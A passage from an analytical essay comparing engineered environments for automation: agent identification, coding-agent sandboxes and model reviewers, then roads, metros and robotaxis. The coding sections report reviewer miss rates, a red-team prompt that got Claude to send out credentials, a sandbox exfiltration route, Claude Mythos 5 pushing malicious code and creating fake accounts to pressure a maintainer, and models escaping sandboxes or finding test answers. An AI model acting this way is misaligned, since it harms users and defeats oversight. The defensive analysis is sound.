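Identification is also hard to enforce. An agent's operator can strip identifying data from what the agent sends, and may be able to remove a hidden watermark. Sites could adapt their anti-bot software to turn away agents without a valid ID, but Chan calls enforcement an open question. The software would first have to detect that a visitor was an agent, which may be difficult when the agent works in a person's own browser. A public ID could also expose what the agent's owner does online, so Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary might hold the owner's identity and release it only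 when necessary.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents that haven't registered anywhere. An investigator puts a distinctive signal called a canary into material that the agent will process, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for the canary to find the account responsible. In tests on real agents, canaries made of particular words worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. Canaries based on meaning survived paraphrasing, and trying to filter them out made agents worse at their tasks. The method needs a supplier with records to search, so it would be much less useful against someone running a downloaded model on their own computer.

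## Coding agents: sandboxes, approval prompts and model reviewers

A coding agent does most of its work on its user's computer, where the user can set limits without asking anyone, whereas a shopping agent depends on what the shop has built. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit a project's files and run commands in a *shell*, a text interface for operating a computer. Without limits, they can do anything their user can, including deleting files and sending private ones to strangers.

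Developers mainly use three kinds of protection. A *sandbox* limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, and the computer enforces those limits whatever the model decides. A *permission prompt* asks a person to approve the agent's next action. A *model reviewer* is a second AI model that allows or blocks actions in that person's place. A sandbox changes the agent's environment, while a model reviewer leaves the environment unchanged and relies on its own judgement of each action.

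### What a sandbox limits

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), which OpenAI published in November, explains how Codex runs commands on a user's machine within file and network limits that the user controls. Bolin writes that OpenAI treats training and alignment as the foundation of an agent's safety, and that it added the sandbox so that Codex could work in the user's existing environment.

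By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere, write only in the folder where the user started it, and use the internet only if the user allows it. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the operating system applies these limits to each command and every program it starts. This matters because one command to run a project's tests may start dozens of other programs.

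Claude Code's sandbox has similar defaults, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read most of the machine, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user forbids it. They can connect to the internet only through a *proxy*, a program that checks each address against an approved list, which starts empty.

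The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without a network limit, an agent under an attacker's control could send out a user's keys, and without a file limit, it could escape the sandbox by tampering with files elsewhere on the machine. If keys are left readable, their safety therefore depends on the network limit holding.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. Scripts the user set to run automatically have the user's full access, and so do local MCP servers, which connect the agent to other software. On Windows, commands run with no sandbox unless the user runs Claude Code inside a Linux subsystem. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it outside. The sandbox is off until the user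 turns it on, whereas OpenAI applies Codex's sandbox automatically in the default mode.

With the sandbox on, an engineer can test a statement such as "No sandboxed command writes outside these folders" without knowing anything about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby's drone is safe inside its block of airspace for the same reason. But the statement covers only sandboxed commands, and a user could easily think it covers everything the agent does.

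Microsoft already supplied two stronger sandboxes that OpenAI could have used for Codex on Windows. They were easier to vouch for, but neither suited the work developers wanted done. AppContainer is meant for programs whose makers know in advance exactly what the program will need to access. Codex runs shells, compilers, package managers and whatever else it decides it needs, so nobody could write that list. The other option, a disposable virtual machine, had a much stronger boundary but didn't contain the user's project and tools. Wiesen's team built its own sandbox from special user accounts, file permissions and firewall rules.

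### Updating a package

A routine upgrade shows where the boundary helps and where it gets in the way. A developer asks an agent to upgrade one of a project's *packages* (bundles of ready-made code) from version 2 to version 3, then run the project's tests. The agent has no network access and can write only in the project folder.

| Step | What happens in the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Find where the project uses the package | Works |
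| Change the version number in the manifest, the project's list of packages | Works, because the manifest is in the project folder |
| Download version 3 from the registry, the site that supplies packages | Fails until someone allows the connection |
| Install it | Works, unless the installer keeps files elsewhere in the user's home folder |
| Run the tests | Works, unless a test needs a website or a database on another machine |
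| Send the change to the team's shared copy of the code | Fails until someone allows the connection |

The boundary is most useful while the package is being installed and tested, because both steps can run code that the developer has never read. Malicious code hidden in version 3 couldn't alter the developer's other projects or send keys to an unlisted address. It could still damage the project itself, though the developer could recover most of the work from saved versions. The protection ends when the developer runs the finished program outside the sandbox, because the malicious code is now part of that program.

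The sandbox is most annoying when it blocks a package download. The developer can add the package registry to the approved list, which allows access to that one address and leaves the file limits in place. Or they can let the whole command run outside the sandbox, which also removes the file limits when unfamiliar code is running for the first time. Either choice gets the package installed, so a developer in a hurry may not notice the difference.

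A blocked connection can also mislead the agent. When a test can't reach its database, the error may look like a fault in version 3, and the agent may try to fix code that works.

A model reviewer would probably approve this job without interrupting anyone. OpenAI's Codex can send blocked network requests and edits outside the permitted folders to a model reviewer instead of the user. Anthropic's reviewer has an exception for installing packages that the project already lists, but the exception wouldn't cover a package that the agent chose to add on its own.

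A sandbox cannot check whether the agent did the job properly. For example, an agent could delete a failing test and report success while staying within all of the sandbox's limits.

### From permission prompts to a model reviewer

Claude Code launched with permission prompts and no sandbox. It could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this seemed workable because most users were developers, who could read a shell command and judge the risk. Within weeks Anthropic noticed *approval fatigue*, in which people read each prompt less carefully as they see more of them. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same problem at Cursor, a rival coding tool.

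Anthropic added the sandbox in October 2025. Claude could do most things inside it without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84 per cent.

That was a large improvement, but Anthropic didn't think the sandbox was enough on its own. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. The package update runs into both problems. Users who tired of prompts and configuration could choose a setting that skipped the prompts altogether, and Anthropic wanted to give them a better option.

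In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a model reviewer called auto mode. On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, while large companies still had to opt in. By December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions started in auto mode for everyone who used Claude Code interactively in a terminal or in the VS Code editor, unless their settings specified otherwise. The sandbox remained optional.

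### How people used the prompts

Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent it gave in March. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful person would have approved those too, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to read.

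The ways people avoided the prompts are better evidence. By June, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules were very broad, such as allowing any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing anything. About 62 per cent had at some point turned off the checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

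Some of those sessions may have been reasonably safe. Anthropic recommends that setting only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, and a developer who followed the advice would have had a strong boundary in place of the prompts. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted Claude more often. They seem to have replaced checking each step with watching the whole job, which takes skill and gets harder as people run several agents at once.

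OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that restrictions led some Codex users to switch to Full Access mode, where the sandbox blocks nothing. Others wrote overly broad rules or approved commands they didn't understand. A tighter sandbox can therefore leave people less safe if it interrupts them so often that they turn it off.

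Anthropic also reports that team and enterprise users of auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Fewer interruptions could well cause such an increase, but early adopters may already be the heaviest users, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

### How the reviewers decide

In auto mode, actions that only read files skip the reviewer, and so do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't sway its decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages or files the agent has read, which keeps most planted instructions away from it.

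The review has two passes. The first is quick and blocks anything doubtful, and the second is slower and reconsiders what the first blocked. Anthropic tested this in March on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The first pass alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of them. Adding the second reduced that to 0.4 per cent.

The second pass also let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee asked for, and the full system missed about nine of them, or 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. If it is 17 per cent and the misses are independent, an agent that overreaches four times has a 53 per cent chance of getting at least one action past the reviewer.

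In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Judging what a user has agreed to is hard because people give short instructions. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean the copies on their own computer, not the ones they share with colleagues. Before Anthropic had the reviewer, it recorded an incident in which Claude misread an instruction and deleted shared branches. Rules about which folders and addresses an agent can use don't depend on interpreting the user's instructions.

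Given the 17 per cent figure, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who had carefully reviewed every action. It still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

OpenAI's Codex runs commands inside a sandbox by default, and its reviewer acts only when the agent asks to do something outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three of the 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user.

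OpenAI uses a separate model as the reviewer because the main agent is meant to finish the task, which gives it a reason to treat the boundary as an obstacle. In tests on invented cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of actions that went too far and 99.3 per cent of those that followed planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and that testers had misled it into approving commands. It also can't catch harm that an agent does entirely inside the sandbox.

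The two products therefore tend to fail differently. Codex can do something unwise inside its sandbox without review, but the damage usually stays in the project folder. If Claude Code's reviewer wrongly approves an action while the sandbox is off, that action can affect anything the user can. Claude Code users can get both protections by turning the sandbox on, because sandboxed commands still go through the usual permission checks unless the user chooses otherwise. Using both seems a better default than either alone, though Anthropic would have to make the sandbox much easier to configure.

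### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare its reviewer with people, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

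The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer did equally well throughout.

Using both would have added very little, because people blocked only six commands that the reviewer allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, and missed the other 110.

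The result is impressive only because the reviewer also blocks few ordinary actions, since a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic measured the rate of blocked ordinary actions separately, on an earlier version of the reviewer.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone paid to get through a study might read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at stake. But real users also approve nearly everything, so the testers may not have been unusual. The experiment is good evidence that a tired person clicking through prompts is a poor safeguard, but it is weaker evidence of how poor that safeguard is.

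The experiment also compared the model reviewer only with people, and not with a sandbox that runs commands without approval. A sandbox would have stopped every command that wrote outside the project or contacted an unapproved address, however long the session was, but it would have let through any that wrecked the project folder. The experiment therefore shows that a model reviewer does better than hurried people, but not whether it does better than a sandbox.

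Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. Deleting rows from a working company database, for example, counted as serious. These percentages cover only flagged sessions. People may also prefer manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic's guidance encourages, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

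Outside testing improved the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the reviewer more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The updated reviewer caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed, but it also missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, no attack using planted instructions succeeded against auto mode, which also suggests that the reviewer is good at spotting outside interference.

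### When the user is the one deceived

A reviewer that checks actions against the user's wishes has trouble when somebody has deceived the user. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request for help and persuaded them to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. When Anthropic then tried the prompt 25 times, Claude sent secret credentials to an outside address in 24 of the attempts.

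The instructions had come from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could reliably prevent this, by blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach. Claude Code's sandbox limits network access by default, but the user has to restrict access to the credentials.

Anthropic sets a tighter boundary for people who can't be expected to judge shell commands. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen, and passwords stay outside it. This isolation also prevents companies' security software from seeing inside the machine. Administrators can get a record of events afterwards, but that is less useful than monitoring them live.

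Sandbox boundaries have failed too. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could get files out of Cowork through an address that the approved list had to include for the product to work. The sandbox worked as specified, but its designers had considered where traffic was going and not everything a program could do there. Anthropic has since tightened the check and now treats approving an address as permission for every function available at it.

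The operating system's isolation held, but a proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's warning that the assumptions about a system's environment are often the hardest part to get right. A mistake of this kind is at least easier to repair than a reviewer's misjudgement, because once engineers have found the gap, they can close it and test that it is closed.

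### Cheaper boundaries

If sandboxes are safe but inconvenient, an obvious step is to make them easier to use. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) introduces three prototypes from the software company Prime Radiant that work with Claude Code, Codex and a smaller agent called Pi. The simplest takes two commands. One starts an emulated Linux computer with access to a single folder, and the other starts Pi, which sends all its commands to that computer.

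Willison calls these sandboxes external because the agent stays outside and only its commands run inside. The agent therefore can't accidentally modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and people can audit the boundary more easily. The emulated computer has no network access until the user allows particular addresses. A proxy can also add a secret key to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without holding the key. That would solve much of the problem of agents being able to read credentials.

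Willison thinks the companies' reviewers "appear to work well". But they belong to particular products and depend on a model judging each action correctly, while a sandbox "doesn't depend on any model's judgment". The difference matters most for people who use cheaper models or run one on their own computer, since those models make more mistakes and follow planted instructions more often. They may get no benefit from improvements to Claude or GPT.

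The prototypes make a strong boundary easy to set up, but the developer still has to keep it up to date. In the package update, the developer would have to allow access to the registry, and later perhaps to the test database. Willison's tools help by showing a log of network requests and letting the user change the rules from a web page. The rules would soon need few changes in a project that uses the same registry and database every day, but a developer who starts something new each morning would still find updating them a chore.

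### Limiting the agent or improving it

A much more serious failure occurred in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test had run with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says that no harm resulted. Anthropic published its own assessment that month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

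A closed network would also have stopped the report from getting out, whatever Claude intended. If the network had instead allowed access to a list of approved addresses that included the code-sharing site, Claude could still have published the report there, and coding agents often need such sites for ordinary work.

A boundary would have protected the report, but it would not have made Claude any less likely to try to publish it. The same model could have done the same thing later for a customer with an open network. A better-behaved model would have stopped to ask when the first upload failed, and would have done so wherever people used it.

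Developers will probably still need boundaries as models improve. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its staff have seen Claude models get out of a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. If that history was already on the machine, a network limit would not have prevented the search, and only better behaviour by the model or a more carefully prepared test could have.

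Cutting off the network completely would save people from deciding which sites to approve, but a developer updating a package can't do that because the new version has to be downloaded.

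## Why some engineered environments lasted and others were dropped

A developer who sets up a sandbox spends their own time and is protected straight away. A state that puts magnets in a highway spends public money and gets little back until other people buy cars that can sense the magnets. The seven cases differ in how soon the builder benefits and how much that depends on other people, as well as in several other ways.

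| Case | Who owns the surroundings | Who pays | Who benefits | Coverage | Is partial adoption useful? | What people can verify | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated highways | States | States for lanes, motorists for cars | Mainly drivers of equipped cars | A 7.6-mile demonstration | Hardly | Spacing and steering in a closed lane | Department of Transportation withdrew its support in 1997 |
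| Driverless metros | Cities or operators | Cities and passengers | Passengers and operators | Stations on the line | Yes, one line at a time | Train-protection software, by proof | Growing since 1981 |
| Warehouse vehicles | Warehouse owner | The same owner | The owner, and workers less clearly | The owner's floors | Yes, one building at a time | Fences, gates and stopping distances | Growing, with fewer fixed paths |
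| Connected roads (V2X) | Road authorities | Governments and car buyers | People near equipped roads | 0.6% of China's roads, scattered American sites | Little, except for fleets on equipped routes | Who sent a message, but not whether it is true | First American radio system dropped, successor spreading slowly |
| Robotaxis | Public authorities own streets, companies own maps | Companies | Riders, companies and other road users | Selected cities | Yes, one area at a time | Service boundaries and, with enough mileage, crash rates | Growing, but California has barred Waymo from freeways |
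| Web agents | Site owners | Site owners | Customers, and shops that gain sales | Few sites have tools, screens reach the rest | Yes, one page at a time | The form and limits of each request | Tools on trial, screens still common |
| Coding agents | Users or employers | Agent makers, and users with their time | Users | Files and addresses the user allows | Yes, one computer at a time | What sandboxed commands can reach | In wide use, though some users turn sandboxes off |

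The robotaxi entry may soon need updating. At the start of December, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that fleets were growing on three continents and that a driverless service had just opened on the Las Vegas Strip.

### When preparation pays for itself

Suppose it costs *c* per kilometre to prepare *K* kilometres of route, and each vehicle then costs *d* less because it needs fewer sensors and less computing. With *N* vehicles, the total saving is *Nd* and the cost is *cK*, so preparation pays when:

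N > cK/d

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is $10,000 and *d* is $20,000. Preparing a warehouse with 2 kilometres of routes would cost $20,000 and break even with one vehicle. Preparing 6.5 million kilometres, roughly all the public roads in the United States, would cost $65 billion and break even at 3.25 million vehicles. That is only about 1 per cent of the country's vehicles, so preparing the roads looks worthwhile.

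Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) similarly argued in *Towards Fully Intelligent Transportation through Infrastructure-Vehicle Cooperative Autonomous Driving* that it would be cheaper to put the intelligence in the road than in the vehicles, because the world had about 1.2 billion vehicles while the United States had only about 4 million miles of public road. They estimated that this would eventually cut the cost of an automated vehicle by more than half. Two of them worked at PerceptIn, which was deploying such a system, so they had an interest in reaching this conclusion.

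Liu and colleagues' design has at least four roadside systems per kilometre. Each has three cameras, three radars, two lidars and a computer, and draws up to 800 watts. At four per kilometre, 6.5 million kilometres of road would need 26 million systems, with a peak demand of about 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Liu and colleagues were working on lighter computers to reduce the power demand.

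Radios alone are much cheaper. *The Cost To Implement a Roadside Unit (RSU) Network* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2023) gives a ten-year cost of $20,000 to $52,000 per kilometre for units one kilometre apart. The higher figure includes laying fibre-optic cable. With the same saving per vehicle, the radios would break even at between 6.5 million and 16.9 million vehicles.

### What the formula leaves out

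The saving *d* is real only if the vehicle can do without the equipment. In the first stage of Liu and colleagues' plan, cars keep all their sensors and the road adds more, so there is no saving on hardware. The saving comes later, when cars start to depend on the road. But a car that might use an unprepared road still needs its full equipment, so *d* is zero and no number of vehicles is enough. A warehouse drive unit never leaves the building, so its maker can safely leave the equipment out.

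The PerceptIn system also used the car's own sensor data whenever it conflicted with data from the roadside sensors. This is a sensible defence against a hacked roadside unit, but it works only if the car's sensors are good enough to detect that the roadside data is wrong.

Maintaining an engineered environment can cost far more than building it. Kloeker, Joeken and Eckstein (2023), in *Economic Analysis of Smart Roadside Infrastructure Sensors for Connected and Automated Mobility*, estimated the cost of covering every intersection in Cologne for 15 years with 8,610 roadside stations. The total ranged from €580 million with ordinary cameras to more than €1.7 billion with the most expensive sensor combinations. With cameras and lidar, construction cost €320 million, or 23 per cent of the total. Running the system cost the other €1.05 billion, mostly for maintenance and for upgrades every four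 years. If each automated car saved €20,000, the savings from 16,000 cars sold over the period would pay for construction, but it would take about 68,500 cars to pay for the whole system.

A company that pays to adapt its warehouse floor for automation keeps the savings, but when a government pays to adapt a public road, the savings go to carmakers or their customers. The government therefore needs a way to recover its money. *Smart Funding for Smart Infrastructure* examines fuel taxes, pooled and local financing, and mileage taxes on automated vehicles, and notes that few American governments have found a stable method.

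This problem was known before the San Diego demonstration. The Urban Institute's *Overcoming Barriers to IVHS* (1995), a draft report for the federal highway agency on traffic-management and driver-information systems, identified cost, and who would cover it, as the greatest barrier, and noted that local agencies were already failing to maintain their advanced traffic signals. Twenty years later, experts described much the same problem with roadside radio in *Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2015), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. They said that installation would be voluntary for states and cities, and that many lacked the money to install or maintain the equipment.

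The formula also assumes that all *N* vehicles arrive at once. In reality, each side may wait for the other to act first, as the Urban Institute warned that carmakers and telecommunications companies would. *An Overview of Automated Highway Systems* (Cheon, 2003) describes a proposal to avoid this delay by converting at least one lane of a regional highway and equipping government and transit vehicles first. Critics replied that the public would pay for lanes that only a few vehicles, mostly owned by the affluent, could use in the early years.

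A recent American grant shows what starting with fleets can cost. According to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*, Maricopa County, Arizona, received $19.6 million to connect 750 roadside units, some of them virtual, to about 400 transit, emergency and freight vehicles. That is about $49,000 per vehicle, though later vehicles could use the same units.

Carmakers' expectations can prolong the wait. A Canadian parliamentarian, quoted on openparliament.ca, summarised witnesses as saying that manufacturers assume the infrastructure will be poor when they design their vehicles. Such a car gains little from a better road, which gives the road authority less reason to build one.

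Safety could change the calculation in the other direction. If preparing the roads saved 1,000 lives a year, and a government valued each at $10 million, the benefit over ten years would be $100 billion. That is more than the $65 billion in the example, even if cars became no cheaper. Metro operators buy platform doors for safety too, since the doors don't make trains cheaper. But people benefit from safer roads even if they contributed nothing to them, and as cars get better at avoiding crashes by themselves, there are fewer left for prepared roads to prevent.

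### Four explanations

Split ownership explains the trouble on public roads well, and its absence explains the success of metros and warehouses. Websites are evidence against this explanation. Thousands of separate owners run them and other companies build the agents and browsers, yet tools for agents have begun to spread because a shop can add one without waiting for the rest. It is not yet clear whether these tools will last, since the main standard is still a draft.

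The share of useful trips that an engineered environment covers from end to end matters more than how many places it reaches. Driverless metros reach even fewer places than the automated highway would have, yet they have been growing for 45 years. Even a short metro line can cover someone's whole journey to work. Poor coverage hurt the automated highway, which would have left most roads and most fatal crashes untouched. A short automated lane covers only the middle of a drive, so the car still needs a capable driver for the rest.

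Radios in cars are the clearest example of a technology that has little value when only partly adopted, because an equipped car needs another equipped car to communicate with. A new driverless metro line has the same weakness during construction, since it can't carry passengers with half its signalling and half its tunnel. Cities still build these lines because one body can commit to the whole project and borrow against it. The low value of partial adoption seems to matter most when no single body can pay for the complete system.

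The last factor is the falling cost of onboard intelligence. Hamilton and a coauthor argued on the Market Urbanism blog that street technology would probably be out of date by the time a city installed it, while carmakers kept improving their sensors in a competitive market. The Autopian quotes a Forbes article that compares this to the internet, where innovation happened in the devices at the edges and the network stayed simple.

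The idea that cheaper computing makes engineered environments unnecessary fits today's self-driving cars better than it fits the 1997 decision to drop magnet-guided highways, when magnets were still more reliable than cameras. Metros also count against it, because most of the growth in driverless lines came while computing was getting cheaper. Amazon has improved the software in its warehouse robots but kept the codes on the floor that they use to navigate.

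Roadside equipment also uses sensors, so cheaper sensors don't automatically favour the car. If *c* and *d* both fell by half, the break-even number would stay at 3.25 million. The advantage shifts to the car because poles, power connections and labour don't get cheaper at the same rate. Suppose sensors and computers make up half of *c*, and their price and *d* both fall by 80 per cent. Then *c* is $6,000, *d* is $4,000, and the break-even number triples to 9.75 million.

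A combination of the four fits the cases better than any one alone. Engineered environments tend to last when somebody can build a useful piece without waiting for others and gains enough from that piece to keep paying for it. A metro operator can do this with one line, Amazon with one building and Waymo with a map of one city, but nobody could do it with the automated highway.

The history of the magnets modestly supports this. Motorists never bought cars that could follow them, but the technology reached trials in snowploughs, where one agency controlled both the road and the vehicle.

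Coding sandboxes fit this pattern less well, because some developers turn theirs off even though they can set one up alone and benefit immediately. The benefit is usually an avoided accident, which is easy to undervalue when the sandbox interrupts work every day. Competition among AI companies could add to the pressure to turn sandboxes off.

### The bitter lesson

Falling computing costs are also central to *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. In chess, researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, and Sutton also sees it in speech recognition and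 computer vision. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress levels off, and methods based on search or learning eventually overtake it.

Sutton was writing about knowledge that researchers build into the agent and didn't discuss changing its surroundings, though his argument could be extended to suggest that a sufficiently capable car will make prepared roads pointless. But two of his best examples, chess and Go, take place in environments that are very easy for a program to interpret. The board shows the whole position, the rules fix the legal moves, and a program can determine who won. Together with computation, these features allowed computers to learn Go by playing against themselves.

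Sutton's examples are all about performance, and he says nothing about safety or verification. His lesson still applies to safety when safety depends on skill. For example, if a larger model trained on more driving is better at avoiding cyclists, fewer cyclists get hurt.

It is much less relevant to how anyone can know beforehand that a system is safe enough. Better performance can even make testing harder, because rarer failures take longer to observe. More computation can help with proof, which is partly search, but engineers still need surroundings simple enough to describe, as they had on Paris line 14.

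The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that image-recognition networks worked partly because people had designed them to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. People also chose the networks' structure and prepared the training data, so human ingenuity was still needed, but in different places. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including the roughly 2,500 watts that a self-driving car's computers used at the time.

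Brooks also expected slowing progress in computer chips to make Sutton's approach impractical, but the success of much larger models since then is evidence against that prediction. His accounting is still useful, and it applies to roads as well as cars. The roadside systems that Liu and colleagues describe draw up to 3,200 watts per kilometre. Even if they did all of the cars' computing, they would save power only with more than about 1.3 automated cars on each kilometre at any time. Many city streets would be busy enough, unlike a country road at night.

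More recent evidence is mixed. An experiment on language models in *Ring-Zero* (2026) supports Sutton. A model with 104 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) learned to lay out its reasoning clearly and check its own answers only with a hand-designed reward, while a model with a trillion parameters learned to do both without one.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, cites a contrary result from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who compared models that predict the forces between atoms. Some of these had symmetries built in, such as the rule that if a molecule turns, the forces turn with it. Those models kept their advantage as they grew, although Sutton had specifically listed symmetries among the things that researchers should not build in. The review also criticises people on both sides for arguing mostly by assertion and isolated demonstrations.

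*Epistemic Compression* (2026) is the reply that bears most directly on safety. It argues that scaling helps in situations like those in the training data, but that simple methods with built-in knowledge do better when conditions shift. This is too sweeping as a general rule, since Waymo's largely learned software has moved to new cities with fairly little adaptation. Such shifts are still a real danger, but an engineered environment can prevent many of them. For example, a fence around a warehouse floor keeps many changes from happening, so the robot's software doesn't have to handle them.

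### Dropped or absorbed

An engineered environment can also survive as part of a more general system. It has been absorbed in this way if the system would have to stop or work very differently without it, as Waymo's vehicles would without their maps and Amazon's would without the codes on its floors. Modern cars would drive as before without the magnets left over from the automated-highway trials, so carmakers have dropped that environment.

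People easily overlook how much automated vehicles depend on engineered environments. *Is it Time to Talk About Autonomous Infrastructure?*, from the North American freight-efficiency group NACFE, says that every developer of autonomous vehicles chose to "go it alone". That is too strong even for roadside radio, since 22 carmakers have joined China's programme, and it leaves out the lane markings and maps that most automated cars use. Stayton's MIT thesis, *Driverless Dreams* (2015), concluded that automated vehicles are far more hybrid than people often recognise. The Wilson Center's *Smart Infrastructure for Smart Cars*, an interview with the researcher Jack Stilgoe, discusses their hidden dependence on physical and digital infrastructure.

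When a company absorbs the work of engineering the environment, as Waymo did with its maps, this often solves the problem of who pays for it. But it can also make the environment harder for outsiders to check, even though the machine can still read it reliably. Anyone can see a hole in a fence, but a regulator needs the company's cooperation to find a gap in a private map.

### Cases that are easy to overlook

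These seven cases were chosen because they are well known, so they are not a random sample, and engineered environments that work well tend to stop attracting attention. Passengers rarely think of a lift as a driverless vehicle that runs in a closed shaft, behind doors that keep people out of its way. Automated container ports rely on fenced yards and on boxes with standard dimensions and corner fittings, which cranes can grip whatever the contents.

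If failures become famous more often than successes, relying on famous cases could badly distort any estimate of how often engineered environments succeed. Suppose 80 out of 100 last and 20 fail, but one failure in ten becomes famous, compared with one success in 40. The famous cases would then be two failures and two successes, which would make the success rate look like 50 per cent instead of 80. An estimate can also be too high, because many small pilots end without anybody writing about them.

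Shipping containers are a useful check on the explanations, which were based on other cases. Ports, shipping lines, railways and lorry firms had different owners, which should have made a common box difficult to adopt, but it spread around the world. The American businessman Malcom McLean began his container service in 1956 with his own ships and containers, so he could make one route useful before the rest of the industry agreed on a standard. That fits the combined explanation, but containers are one more famous success. A better test would start with a list of projects made before anyone knew their outcomes.

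The newest engineered environments are also too recent to show whether they will last. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code only in October 2025, and websites began testing WebMCP in 2026. Driverless metros, by comparison, have run since 1981, through several generations of computers.

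## Will competition push AI systems out of restricted environments?

Sandboxes and tools for web agents are too new to have proved durable, and there is a fairly simple argument that they won't last. In a *restricted deployment*, a company releases an AI system that can act only through a sandbox, a fixed set of APIs or both. The restrictions make the system less useful, so a rival attracts customers by giving its own system more access. The first company then loosens its restrictions to keep up, before anyone has shown that the system is safe without them.

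The earlier cases support some of these steps better than others.

| Step | Evidence from the earlier cases | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions cost usefulness | Yang and Hu's most protective interface supported 23 of 50 workflows, while the least protective supported 46 | Strong |
| Customers notice | Many Claude Code users turned off its checks, and Waymo's California rides fell after it stopped freeway trips | Fairly strong |
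| Rivals offer more access | Perplexity's browser shops on Amazon's site against Amazon's wishes, but OpenAI turns Codex's sandbox on by default | Mixed |
| Restrictions loosen before anyone has shown safety | Waymo returned to freeways before it had solved its trouble with roadworks, but the public record doesn't show why | Weak |

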